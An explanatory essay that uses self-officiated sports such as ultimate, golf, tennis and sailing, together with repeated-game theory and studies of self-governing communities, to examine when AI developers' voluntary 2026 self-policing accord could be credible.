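# What self-officiating sports reveal about when AI developers can credibly self-police

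## What is self-officiating, and why compare it with AI companies?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters outside the White House that AI companies "have to self-police", on the day he and the leaders of six technology firms signed a voluntary accord on AI. He said the accord would be "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This raises the question of when such a promise is credible, meaning that an outsider who does not trust the companies still has reason to expect them to keep it. Several sports have depended on such promises for decades, long enough for people to see when players follow the rules without a referee and when they don't.

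### Sports in which the players are the officials

In a self-officiated sport, the players themselves call violations and settle disputes, with no referee or with one who serves only as a backstop. In most organised sports, the players try to win while someone with no stake in the result watches for fouls. Self-officiating gives both jobs to the players. USA Ultimate, which governs the sport of ultimate in the United States, gives each player three roles: competitor, teammate and official. A good teammate corrects a wrong call by their own side. In *Competitive Team Sport Without External Referees*, a philosophical study of ultimate, Thonhauser (2022) argues that the sport has at least as many referees as players on the field.

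Ultimate is the clearest case of self-officiating among team sports. Two teams pass a flying disc and score by catching it in the opposing endzone, without a referee even at world championships. Golfers count their own penalty strokes, and amateur tennis players mostly call the lines on their own side of the net. Curlers and racing sailors report their own rule breaches even when officials are present. In pickup basketball, the informal game that regulars and strangers play on public courts, the players call all the fouls.

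A sport can give outside officials some power and still be self-officiated, but how much is a matter of degree. Ultimate in the United States and Canada has neutral observers who rule mainly when the players cannot agree and who can penalise misconduct. Under World Curling's *The Rules of Curling and Rules of Competition* (2026), umpires may step in at any time during a competition. A semi-professional ultimate league in North America went further and brought in regular referees, so it no longer counts as self-officiated.

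### Three arrangements under one word

Self-policing means setting, checking and enforcing one's own rules, alone or with one's competitors. Trump's remark would fit any of three arrangements, which work quite differently.

Self-officiating can mean reporting yourself. The R&A's *The Game, Player Conduct and the Rules* requires golfers to recognise their own breaches and apply the penalties to their own scores. If a golfer takes reasonable care in estimating where her ball crossed into a pond, the estimate stands even if video later proves it wrong. But a player who knows about a penalty and deliberately leaves it off is disqualified. So are two players who agree to ignore a rule, once either has started the round, even if neither has yet acted on the agreement. That provision is relevant to any group that polices itself, because its members can agree to ignore one another's breaches.

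Curling relies on the same habit. World Curling asks players who discover that they have broken a rule to be "the first to divulge the breach". If a curler's broom touches her own team's stone as it travels down the ice, her team takes the stone out of play immediately. If the touch happens nearer the target, a curler who admits it lets her opponents choose the remedy. The weakness of this system is that it depends on the person with the most to lose by speaking.

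In another arrangement, your opponent does the job. In ultimate, a player makes a call by saying during play that somebody has broken a rule. The other player can contest the call by saying it is wrong, which triggers a set procedure for resuming play. Thonhauser sees an advantage over ordinary refereeing here, because a footballer can hide a foul from the referee but can hardly hide it from the person he fouled, who felt the contact and usually knows whether it made a difference.

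But an opponent has reasons to see fouls that did not happen. The sociologist DeLand spent three years among the pickup players at a court in Santa Monica, California, and recorded more than 200 disputes for *Basketball in the Key of Law* (2013). The players rarely gave one another the benefit of the doubt. They kept track of every bump and slap they took, since any of them could support a call.

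In a tennis match without officials, each player calls the balls that land on her own side. These are her opponent's shots, so she wins a point whenever she calls one out. To offset this incentive, USTA's *Friend at Court* (2025), the handbook of the United States Tennis Association, awards every doubtful ball to the opponent: "A ball 99% out is still 100% good." A player who did not see the bounce cannot ask to replay the point. Net touches and double bounces are self-reported, and only the player who committed the fault may call it. The association's league matches are among those played under these rules, according to *On the court match play rules*, a local league's guide.

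The word also covers rulings by a body that the group has set up. Sailing has such a body, the protest committee, and combines it with both of the other arrangements. US Sailing's *Understanding the Racing Rules of Sailing Through 2028* (2024) describes a "no-referee" system. A crew that touches a mark, one of the buoys that define the course, can penalize itself by sailing one full turn, or two if it fouls another boat. If the crew does nothing, a rival can protest. After the race, the committee holds a hearing to review the incident with the sailors involved and decide how the rules apply.

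Each stage supports the one before it. A two-turn penalty is lighter than a disqualification, so a sailor who expects a protest has a selfish reason to own up on the water. That reason weakens when a protest seems unlikely, and US Sailing complains of competitors who "never drop out" because they bet that the other boat will not go through with a protest.

A protest committee still belongs to the sport it judges. For an AI company, an outside check is a person or body that the company does not control and that can see its conduct and rule on it. Whether a body the industry created could count as one depends on who appoints it, who pays it and what it is allowed to examine.

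### The companies and their rule books

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, summarise a contract or answer a medical question without a separate program for each task. The main American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Leaders from all five signed the accord, as did the head of Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the others.

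These companies' closest equivalent to a rule book is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might commit a company to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if it could. The comparison with sport is imperfect here, because a golfer applies rules that a governing body wrote for everyone, whereas a developer writes its own framework, applies it to itself and can change it.

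All three arrangements have possible counterparts in the industry. A developer reports itself when it publishes a bad test result. A rival makes a call when it tests a competitor's model and announces a breach. The companies could also set up a joint panel to rule on their conduct. NPR lists three steps from the accord: internal controls, an external auditor for each company, and a board committee to weigh the auditors' reports. These steps rely on self-reporting and on reviewers close to the company, and rivals have no part in them.

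### Five conditions

Five features of self-officiated sport could explain why players keep rules that no referee enforces.

- The community is small enough for players to know one another and to hear how others behave.
- The same people play each other repeatedly, so anyone who cheats today has to face the victims again.
- The stakes are low, so cheating brings little gain.
- Conduct is visible, so other players can see a breach when it happens.
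- The players share a strong culture, in which they have learned the same idea of fair play and think less of those who violate it.

These are hypotheses, and the evidence for them is uneven. The hypothesis about culture has the most explicit defence. Thonhauser argues that players can referee themselves only where they trust one another's good faith, and that ultimate builds this trust through conventions, rituals and training. He draws on the rules of ultimate and the work of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people arguing sincerely and on equal terms can let the better argument decide. This explains how culture could make self-officiating work, but Thonhauser does not compare teams with strong and weak cultures, so his argument does not show how much difference culture makes.

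The writers disagree about how stakes affect self-refereeing. Thonhauser argues that as the level of competition in ultimate rises, it becomes less and less plausible that self-refereeing has worked only because little was at stake. Contexts' *Rules without Referees*, a magazine essay by someone who has played ultimate for more than 35 years, gives a gloomier account of the sport's top level in the 1980s, when teams competed for national titles without prize money or television coverage. Some players cheated outright, but more often well-meaning players lost their objectivity in the heat of the game.

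Money may be a poor measure of stakes. The Santa Monica basketball players had no material reward to play for either, although a losing team could face a long wait for its next game, and they still argued vigorously. DeLand thinks the arguing was part of the point, because it made the game count as something more serious than messing about. A game with many disputes isn't necessarily badly policed. These players made calls, disputed them, and eventually stopped arguing and played on. Unrefereed rules work if people mostly keep them and carry on when they disagree, and counting disputes doesn't show whether they do.

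### What sport can and cannot show about companies

Writers on AI governance have drawn on sport before, for other purposes. Ethical Reckoner's *On climbing competitions and AI governance*, a newsletter essay, starts from a contest with 41 short climbs in which only a competitor's best five count. The sensible plan is to complete a few manageable climbs before attempting the hard ones, and the essay recommends the same approach to AI policy. It does not discuss climbing without a referee. The author concedes that the stakes in climbing are considerably lower, and that one climber's result does not depend on another's, which is not true of organisations trying to govern AI.

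AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* comes closer to the problem of self-policing. It criticises proposals for licensed private organisations to audit or certify developers, because the developers would typically choose and pay the organisation that judges them. It favours compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. The objection to these private organisations applies at least as strongly to any panel that the companies might create among themselves.

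The essay in Contexts extends its argument from sport to business. If well-meaning frisbee players cannot regulate themselves in a game with no tangible rewards, its author asks, what would most people do in business without objective enforcement? The inference has some force, because self-regulation should be easier when there is less to gain. But it isn't conclusive, because business differs from frisbee in more than its stakes. Companies keep records, employ people who may object, and answer to boards, customers and courts, any of which could make a company easier to hold to its word than a player in a close final. The essay also includes a case where self-regulation works, a New York league in which its author plays every week without observers or referees. Games there are competitive, and disputes are rare.

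Comparing games in which self-officiating worked with those in which it broke down can identify the conditions that mattered, and we can then check whether AI developers meet them. The comparison can't prove that companies will behave like players, and some of the differences are fundamental. A fouled player is on the field and has the right to call the foul, whereas most of the people harmed when an AI developer cuts corners are somewhere else. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made this complaint about the accord, telling the Associated Press that the American people carry the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions.

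Players can also undo much of the damage in a game. When ultimate players can't resolve a dispute, they return the disc to the last point everyone agreed on. Curlers put displaced stones back where they were. If an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, nobody can reverse the harm this way.

An AI developer is also more like a team than a single player. In ultimate, if a player breaks the rules on purpose, the captains can take over the discussion and decide the outcome. Thonhauser finds no remedy within the game for a whole team that breaks the rules on purpose, only measures that others can take afterwards from outside it.

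## How do players enforce rules without a referee?

Players without a referee follow a procedure that determines who may stop the game, what each side says, and where play restarts if they can't agree. Ultimate is a good example because its players collide at speed and often sincerely disagree about who caused the collision.

### One disputed foul in ultimate

Suppose an attacker jumps for a long pass in the endzone, a defender hits her arm, and the disc falls to the ground. If nobody makes a call, the defenders get the disc. Under the international rules from the World Flying Disc Federation, or WFDF (2025), only the fouled player can call a foul. Her teammates normally can't call it for her, however clearly they saw the contact.

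In ultimate, a player has to call "foul" as soon as she recognises the breach, and only if it was serious enough to change the outcome or endanger somebody. How sure she must be depends on where she is playing. WFDF's official annotations to the rules (2026) require reasonable grounds to think that a breach might have occurred. USA Ultimate's *Official Rules of Ultimate 2026-2027* require her to have perceived the breach with certainty, so a suspicion isn't enough. The American standard should produce fewer false calls but leave more fouls uncalled.

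A call made while the disc is in the air doesn't stop play immediately. If one of the caller's teammates catches the disc, the catch stands, because the foul didn't disadvantage their team. In this example the disc fell, so play stops, and players who hear the call repeat it until everyone has stopped.

The defender can now accept the call, or say "contest" if he thinks there was no foul or the contact was too slight to matter. The two players explain what they believe happened and listen to each other. Others with a good view can contribute, and a player who thinks a teammate has made a wrong call should say so. According to the annotations, players should give evidence that others can test, such as the moment when a foot moved. Players without a common language can act the incident out, for instance by striking the back of their own hand to show where the contact was. Players can look at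 video if it is available and would not delay the game unreasonably. WFDF suggests a limit of 45 seconds for the discussion. In the United States, players should usually take no more than 30 seconds to settle the matter or ask an observer, if the game has one.

If the defender accepts the foul, the attacker gets the disc where the foul happened, walks to the nearest point on the goal line and passes from there. This is slightly worse for her than a clean catch, which would have been a goal. If he had knocked the disc out of her hands after she caught it, she would get the goal.

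If he contests the foul and neither persuades the other, the disc goes back to the thrower and everyone returns to where they stood when the thrower released it. A thrower must release the disc before the defender guarding him counts aloud to ten. After a contested foul, the count resumes one number higher than it had reached, but no higher than six, so the thrower gains time only if it had passed six. A count that had reached eight, for example, resumes at six.

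If the caller decides during the discussion that she was wrong, she says "retracted", and play resumes as though she had committed the breach herself.

When a foul dispute goes unresolved, the disc returns to the thrower, so the attackers lose the ground the pass would have won and the defenders lose the possession they would have gained from the incomplete pass. But a dishonest player can still gain a little. An attacker who drops an easy catch and invents a foul gets a second attempt, and a defender who contests a genuine foul keeps the attackers away from the goal line. Some players noticed this long ago. Rauch's *Spirit of The Game History* reproduces the recollections of Gary McGivney, who became national director of the sport's American association in 1986. He remembered defenders who blatantly ran into receivers because they knew the disc would go back to the thrower.

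Under the sport's first rules, which high-school students in New Jersey wrote in 1970, teams without a referee could settle a dispute by flipping a coin. The coin flip gave a player who invented a foul an even chance of getting everything he asked for, whereas under the present rule the most he can get from an unresolved dispute is another try.

This mild remedy suits honest mistakes. For deliberate or outrageous breaches, the two captains can agree on something stronger, such as awarding the goal if a defender fouls a receiver in the endzone through grossly dangerous play. The annotations also treat it as cheating to keep calling trivial breaches to disrupt the opponents' rhythm, and they count repeating a breach after a captain or official has explained the rule as a sign of intent. The weakness is that the offender's own captain must agree to the stronger remedy.

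Enforcement relies on players reporting their own breaches as well as on calls from opponents. A player who commits a breach that nobody calls should tell the other team without stopping play.

### Knowing the rules and rating the other team

Self-officiating works only if the players know the rules. In other sports a referee can know them on everyone's behalf, but an ultimate player who misunderstands them will sincerely make bad calls. WFDF therefore requires every player to know the rules and every team to teach them. Experienced players must help a novice who breaks a rule out of ignorance. USA Ultimate lets players contest a call because they disagree about how a rule applies, provided they have read and understood the rules. A player who shouts the wrong term has still made a valid call, but should learn the right term afterwards.

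After the game, each team gives the other a spirit score, a rating of how fairly it played. The name comes from "Spirit of the Game", the principle that every player is responsible for fair play. WFDF's *Spirit Rules & Scoring* has players rate their opponents and themselves on how well they knew and followed the rules, whether they avoided physical contact, how fairly they judged, whether they kept their temper and a good attitude, and how respectfully they talked to the other team.

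At larger tournaments, a spirit captain from each team collects the scores and passes them to a spirit director, who looks for signs of trouble and awards a prize to the team with the highest score. A scoring sheet from WFDF (2020) lists telling teammates about their wrong or unnecessary calls as an example of fair-mindedness, so a team can earn credit for correcting its own side, which is hard to reward in any other way.

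The American version is now simpler. According to USA Ultimate's *Spirit Scoring System 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), teams give zero to four points in each of three categories: knowledge and use of the rules, fouls and body contact, and communication and conduct. A good game normally earns two points in each, for a total of 6 out of 12. The older system had five categories and a normal total of 10 out of 20. USA Ultimate changed it to merge overlapping categories and respond to concerns that bias can affect the ratings. In *Examples for Spirit of the Game Scoring* (2025), it advises raters, "When in doubt, trust the other team."

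A spirit score comes too late to correct a call and doesn't change who won. But it can record behavior that no single call would show, such as contesting every foul or arguing until the opponents give up. The raters are hardly neutral, though, since they may have just lost to the team they are rating. Teams can also raise complaints in person. They often meet in a circle after a game to discuss how it went, and captains can halt a game that is becoming hostile so both teams can talk.

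### How other sports divide the work

In golf, the player who breaks a rule does most of the enforcing, and the R&A sets penalties meant to cancel any advantage the breach could have brought. The penalty is one stroke for a breach with little potential advantage. For most others, it is two strokes in stroke play, where the lowest total wins, or loss of the hole in match play, where two sides compete hole by hole. Neither the player nor the committee running the competition can change these penalties, but two match-play opponents who are unsure about a rule may agree on how to decide the question.

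A golfer benefits from a low score, so in stroke play a marker, usually a fellow player, keeps her card. Under the R&A's *Player responsibility in Stroke Play*, the marker enters and certifies the score for each hole, and the player then checks the card, certifies it and returns it to the committee. She can't change a score without the marker's agreement or the committee's approval. Under the R&A's *Wrong score for hole on returned scorecard*, a score that is too high stands, while one that is too low normally means disqualification.

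The marker can certify only what the marker knows. If a golfer nudges her ball while alone among the trees and says nothing, her card will look normal. The committee can disqualify her for knowingly leaving out a penalty, but only if it finds out that she moved the ball.

Tennis without an umpire has the opposite problem. Both players can usually see the bounce, but the player making the call gains by calling the ball out. As USTA explains, she must give her opponent the benefit of any doubt, so her job differs from that of an official, who decides impartially. A scrupulous player will often keep a ball in play that might have been out. Giving the opponent the benefit of the doubt began as a custom. According to USTA Texas' *Code of Conduct*, the principle "cannot be found in the rules", which is one reason players need a separate code.

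Tennis Canada's *Player Notice* also requires players to make calls promptly after the bounce and loudly enough for the opponent to hear, which makes it harder to wait and see how a rally turns out. A player who calls a ball out and then realises it was good replays the point, but only the first time and only if the opponent's shot wasn't a winner. Without these limits, a player in trouble could call a good shot out and then "correct" herself to get a replay.

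Tournament tennis matches without a chair umpire still have officials nearby. *Matches without CU Guidelines for Referees*, the international procedures for matches with no chair umpire (CU), advises the referee and assistants to walk around the courts as much as possible so that players can easily find one. Under Tennis Australia's procedures (2024), an official who has to take over a match as chair umpire makes all the line calls from then on. A player who makes a blatantly wrong call loses the point, and may also receive a conduct violation if the official thinks the call was deliberate. Canadian tournaments have a schedule of penalties for incorrect line calls, which can include the loss of a game. Under Tennis Canada's *Summary of Changes* (2026), a deciding tie-break counts as a single game, so a player who receives a game penalty during one loses the match.

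In sailing, a rival crew can file a protest, but a protest committee decides it. The committee hears the case after the race, so it has more time to weigh the evidence than two ultimate players, who have 45 seconds to discuss a call. The hearing can wait because the boats can keep racing while the dispute is open, whereas an ultimate team can't throw the next pass until it knows who has the disc.

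When a curler admits touching her own team's stone near the target, the opponents choose the remedy, so she does not have to judge where the stone would have stopped. She could hardly do that impartially.

Pickup basketball has the least formal arrangement. The Santa Monica players DeLand studied had no written rule for ending an argument and resuming play.

| Sport | Who makes the call | What happens when the sides disagree | Penalty | Who stands behind the players |
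|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate | The fouled player | After a short discussion, the disc usually goes back to the thrower | None for an honest breach; captains can agree on a remedy for a deliberate one | Captains, and observers at some North American games |
| Golf | The player who broke the rule | A referee or the committee rules, if necessary after play has continued | One stroke, two strokes or loss of the hole; disqualification for serious cases | The marker and the committee |
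| Tennis without an umpire | The player on whose side the ball lands | Any doubt favours the opponent; at a tournament, players can turn to an official | A replay or a lost point; more for deliberate or repeated wrong calls at some tournaments | A referee who moves between courts, at tournaments |
| Sailing | The offending crew, or a rival that protests | A hearing after the race | One or two turns; disqualification is possible after a protest | The protest committee |
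| Curling | The player who touched the stone | An umpire can step in | Removal of the stone, or a remedy that the opponents choose | Umpires, in competitions that have them |
| Pickup basketball | The player who claims the foul | The players argue until play resumes | No official penalty | Nobody official |

### Two features that recur

The person wronged is usually present and entitled to make the call, as in ultimate, pickup basketball and, through the protest, sailing. Where this isn't quite true, other safeguards tend to compensate. In tennis, the player who hit a good shot is present but her opponent makes the call, so the code settles every doubt in the hitter's favour. In stroke-play golf, a false score harms the whole field, most of whom are elsewhere on the course. Golf therefore uses markers, and disqualifies players for offences that would lead only to a restart in ultimate.

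A player who feels wronged can make a call, but somebody still has to decide whether a breach occurred, and being wronged doesn't make the player a good judge. Thonhauser points out that players can ask whoever had the best view, including substitutes and even spectators, whereas a referee may be standing in the wrong place. He also accepts that the people they ask may be biased without knowing it.

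Self-officiated sports also tend to settle before the game what happens when players disagree about a call. At that point, neither team knows which side of a dispute it will be on. Once a disc has hit the ground, each team can see which remedy would help it and would probably argue for that one. With the procedure already settled, teams can disagree about the foul as long as they accept what follows. Pickup basketball has no such rule, and its players argue a great deal, although DeLand's account suggests that they would argue even with one.

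AI companies could borrow this second feature without having to trust one another's judgement. They could agree in advance on what a company does while it disputes a rival's or auditor's claim that it broke its safety rules. For example, it might hold back the model in question until someone has checked the claim. Delaying a model would hurt a company much more than replaying a pass hurts a team, so companies would have more reason to resist such a rule, and rivals more reason to abuse it.

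### Refereeing as reasoned discussion

In ultimate, the disc goes back only after the players have tried to persuade each other. Thonhauser is interested in this attempt, and he argues that the sport's rules closely match Habermas's account of communication. In that account, anyone who says something in earnest also vouches for it in several ways, which Habermas calls "validity claims" (four in his early work), and a listener can ask for reasons for each one.

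An attacker who calls a foul makes all four claims: that her words are comprehensible, that the contact happened, that she believes what she is saying, and that the rules forbid this kind of contact. The rule book sets corresponding duties, requiring players to explain their view clearly and briefly, be objective, be truthful, and know the rules. The defender can challenge any of her claims. He might say that he never touched her, or admit the contact but argue that the rules allow it.

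Players in ultimate must also let their opponents speak, consider their view, use respectful language, and include whoever saw the play best. These duties resemble what Habermas called the ideal speech situation, in which everyone with something relevant to say can say it, all have an equal chance to speak, and nobody deceives or applies pressure. Habermas thought that people who argue seriously have to proceed as if this were possible, though he didn't think real conversations achieve it.

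Thonhauser contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's approach, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in the outcome. In principle, one impartial person could answer that question alone, much as a referee does. Ultimate players know which side they are on, and the rules require them to hear each other's reasons. The contrast fits the fallback less well than the discussion, because players accept the fallback before they know whom it will help, which somewhat resembles Rawls's approach.

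Thonhauser observes that when discussion doesn't settle a dispute about a foul, players would rather leave it undecided than strike a deal, because a deal reflects what each side can extract from the other and has little to do with what happened. For example, two teams might trade a doubtful foul now for a favour later, or place the disc halfway between the two positions. The rules do require players to choose the midpoint for some minor questions of position, such as where the thrower should restart.

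He also connects self-refereeing with ultimate's lack of penalties. In basketball or football, a team may decide that a foul is worth the penalty. Ultimate has no penalty to deter fouls, so the game would become unplayable if players fouled on purpose whenever it helped. They have to regard intentional fouls as cheating, whatever the likely gain. Thonhauser wonders whether a self-officiated sport with penalties would make deliberate breaches acceptable, and says that no such sport exists. Golf and sailing look like counterexamples. A golfer adds penalty strokes to her own score, and a sailor who admits a foul sails extra turns, yet golf disqualifies players who knowingly hide a penalty. The lack of penalties may be important to how ultimate works, but self-officiating in general doesn't require it.

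Discussion has limits that penalties wouldn't remove. Players can rarely hear every witness in forty-five seconds, especially through an interpreter. Prejudices from outside the game can affect whose account people believe. Players also have to switch within moments from wanting badly to win to judging fairly. Thonhauser compares the practice this takes with the years an athlete spends learning to compete.

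Thonhauser's central conclusion is that self-refereeing depends on trust, which follows from the claim to sincerity. A defender can check some of what the attacker says against video or a teammate's view, but he can't check whether she is sincere. If he assumes she is lying, no explanation will help. Thonhauser has no recordings of real disputes, though, and so can't say how often arguments on the field change anyone's mind. Players can also get through a single dispute without trusting each other at all, by falling back on sending the disc back. This doesn't work for a whole game, because a team can force the disc back by contesting every foul, and its opponents can avoid that only by playing so well that nobody has anything to call.

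## Why would a player who could cheat choose not to?

Trust between players may have a practical basis. A player who will meet the same people next week can lose more by cheating them than she gains. Economists model this situation as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

### The price of one violation

Suppose a player can gain g by breaking a rule once, and the chance that the others notice is p. If they notice, they stop cooperating with her, and she loses L in every later round, perhaps because nobody wants her on their team. The weight she puts on the next round compared with this one is d, a number between 0 and 1. It is low if she is impatient or if there may not be a next round.

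She gets the gain now, but the losses begin one round later. A loss of L in the next round counts as L × d today, a loss in the round after that counts as L × d × d, and so on. These shrinking amounts add up to L × d/(1−d). She suffers them only if somebody notices, so the expected cost of cheating is p times that sum. Keeping the rule pays when:

g ≤ p × L × d/(1−d)

If g = 1, L = 0.5, p = 0.8 and d = 0.9, then d/(1−d) is 9, so all future rounds together matter to her as much as nine rounds played today. The right side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 9 = 3.6. Cheating gains her 1 and loses her 3.6 on average, so she keeps the rule. She can't do better by cheating repeatedly until somebody notices, because each violation has the same gain and the same larger expected loss.

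Changing any one of three numbers can make cheating the better choice. If the others would notice only one violation in five, so that p = 0.2, the right side falls to 0.9. If she cares less about the future, so that d = 0.6, it falls to 0.6. If a single violation would gain her 5, the gain exceeds the right side's original value of 3.6.

The example with g = 5, which resembles the usual argument that self-officiating can't survive high stakes, assumes that L stays the same. But larger stakes can also raise L, since a professional has more to lose from exclusion than an amateur does. If L rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while g rises to 5, the right side becomes 5.04 and the rule just holds. If g and L grow in proportion, the stakes make no difference. Self-officiating is at risk when the prize for one violation grows faster than the value of staying in the game, as it might in a championship final.

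A guilty conscience lowers g. If guilt takes 0.2 off a violation that would otherwise gain a player 1, g falls to 0.8, which is low enough to keep her honest even when p is 0.2 and the right side is 0.9. Conscience matters most when nobody is watching. For the golfer alone among the trees, p is close to zero, so the threat of losing future games is almost no deterrent.

The threat is also weaker when players know which round will be the last. In that round there is no future cooperation to lose, so a player without a conscience cheats. If everyone expects this, such a player has no reason to behave well in the second-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who don't know which round will be the last avoid this problem.

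### Honesty is possible but not guaranteed

Wolitzky uses a standard example in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of the economic theory. Two players each earn 1 in a round when both cooperate and nothing when both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 1 + g, and the partner takes a loss. If the players always notice cheating and respond by never cooperating again, p and L are both 1, so cooperation can last when g is at most d/(1−d).

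But permanent cheating is stable too, because a player who expects the other to cheat only loses by playing honestly. So when the inequality holds, players can stay honest if they expect honesty from each other, but how they come to expect it needs a separate explanation.

Laboratory games suggest that cooperation is harder in larger groups. In the experiments in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), when cooperating cost $1, players cooperated in 79.2% of their initial decisions in groups of four and 35.7% in groups of ten. When the cost rose to $9, players in groups of four cooperated in 3.5% of their initial decisions. A shared sporting culture may help by giving newcomers a reason to expect fair play before they have seen much of it.

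### Honest mistakes and false accusations

The inequality assumes that players never punish an honest person. Suppose instead that an honest player faces a false accusation in each round with probability q. Cheating now raises her chance of punishment only from q to p. Honesty is also worth less to her, because a false accusation will eventually end the cooperation anyway. With permanent punishment, the right side becomes:

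(p − q) × L × d/(1 − d(1−q))

When q is zero, this is the same as before. With the original numbers, a false accusation in one round out of ten reduces the right side from 3.6 to about 1.7. One in five reduces it to 0.96, so a gain of 1 is enough to make cheating worthwhile. False accusations therefore make honesty less attractive, in addition to hurting honest players.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem among firms that agree to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not its rivals' output, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether somebody overproduced or customers bought less. In the model, whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more at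 first but makes this costly period more likely.

When these incentives balance, no firm cheats, but punishments still happen because demand sometimes falls by itself. Although the firms know that nobody cheated, they have to carry out the punishment because excusing low prices would give each of them a reason to overproduce. In one illustration, a normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week punishment, or about one punishment a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s. A temporary breakdown in cooperation can be part of a self-policing system that works.

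Permanent punishment is often harsher than it needs to be. In the original example without false accusations, losing cooperation for four rounds means an expected loss of 1.24, which is enough to deter a gain of 1. Three rounds fall just short, with an expected loss of 0.98. Punishment beyond four rounds isn't needed to deter this player, and it increases the harm from any mistake. Ultimate's mild remedy for a contested foul limits that harm, but the sport then has to rely more on conscience and reputation.

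Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a more general limit on the incentives that repeated play can provide:

gain from cheating ≤ √(d/(1−d) × detectability × payoff variance)

Detectability measures how much the evidence changes when a player cheats. It is zero if a group accuses honest and dishonest players at the same rate, however many cheats it catches. Payoff variance measures how much a player's results vary during the game, which matters because rewards and punishments work by changing those results. The theorem covers every strategy the players could sensibly settle on.

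People may also keep quiet about a real violation because they fear a false accusation in return. Wolitzky describes research on eBay sales in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings soon after buyers did, especially when both ratings were negative, so a cheated buyer had a reason to say nothing. In 2008, eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings. Spirit scores in ultimate could have the same problem if a team can see its opponents' rating before giving its own.

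### Whalers who made their own rules

So far the rule has been fixed, but groups that police themselves often write their own rules. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson claims that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that make their members better off as a whole. He calls a group close-knit when its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line. He expects these rules to limit both what members lose through disputes and what they lose when people have no reason to do useful work.

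His evidence comes from whaling, mostly between 1750 and 1870. Crews often disputed who owned a whale that one crew had harpooned and another had caught. Off Greenland, British crews hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, with harpoons tied to their boats. A whale belonged to a crew as long as the line held. Sperm whales swim faster and fight harder, so lines were more likely to break. Where crews hunted them, a whale tended to belong to the first crew to harpoon it, if that crew kept up the chase.

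The Greenland rule was easier to apply, but the sperm-whale rule gave crews a better reason to attempt the dangerous first strike. Whalers never simply gave the whale to whoever had the carcass, as that rule would have encouraged crews to wait and take other crews' catches.

Whaling ships hunted in every ocean, but their captains came from a few ports where people gossiped about misconduct at sea. Crews also visited each other when their ships met. Ellickson notes that American whalers went more than a century without asking American courts to settle who owned a whale caught at sea. The five reported cases on such disputes all came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, and at least four concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862.

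American whaling had begun to decline by then. Ellickson suggests that the whalers who ended up in court saw themselves as nearing their "last periods of play", so they had less reason to protect their relationships, which means a lower d in the inequality. His other explanation is that the slower whales in those waters may have suited a different rule from the one American crews were used to.

Ellickson worked out his explanation after he knew the rules, and he admits that such explanations can be too neat. He thinks his theory could predict which rules a group would avoid, but perhaps not exactly which one it would choose.

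### Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a limited natural resource, such as a fishing ground, a forest or an irrigation system. The groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990) had between 50 and 15,000 members. The ones that lasted had several things in common:

- It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries were.
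- The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people they affected could help change them.
- The people who checked compliance were users themselves or answered to the users.
- Penalties depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.
- Users had a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government let them make their own rules.

Larger systems also had several layers of organisation. Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary.

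Her findings on monitoring are evidence against relying on culture alone. She argues that if reputation and shared norms had been enough, these communities would not have spent time and money on checking and punishing one another. They often kept the effort and expense of checking low. Where farmers took turns using irrigation water, the next farmer waited nearby and could see if the current one ran over time. In some Spanish systems, guards kept part of the fines.

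Monitoring also reassured the people who did it. Ostrom thinks most users will keep a rule if they believe most others are keeping it, because nobody wants to be the only one making sacrifices. A farmer who checks on his neighbours and finds no violations learns that he isn't alone in following the rule.

The first penalty for a violation was usually small. A small fine reminded the violator that others were watching, while a large one could make an ordinary person in temporary trouble resent the whole system. Repeat offenders faced heavier penalties, which could end in banishment. Ostrom found no case like the models in which one violation makes everyone stop cooperating.

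The right amount of tolerance depends on the harm one violation can do. During the depression of the 1930s, people in the Japanese village of Yamanaka secretly cut more wood than the rules allowed. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and thought the problem would pass, and the forest survived. In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought made it very tempting to break the dikes and steal water. A single theft could do serious damage, and even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended.

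### How the five conditions affect the inequality

Visible conduct raises p, and repeated play raises d by making another meeting more likely. Low stakes keep g small but can also keep L small. A small community raises p because news travels quickly, and it raises L because a player whom everyone avoids has nowhere else to go. Wolitzky points out that people on large online marketplaces can often quit and return under a new name, so they can never lose more than it takes to start again.

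A strong shared culture can lower g through guilt, or raise L by making people more willing to shun a cheat. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, that helps separate these effects. Participants gave equally to members of their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient couldn't identify them, but gave substantially more to their own group when the recipient could. The researchers concluded that fear of punishment explained the difference. If sporting cultures work the same way, they will do less to prevent violations that nobody can trace.

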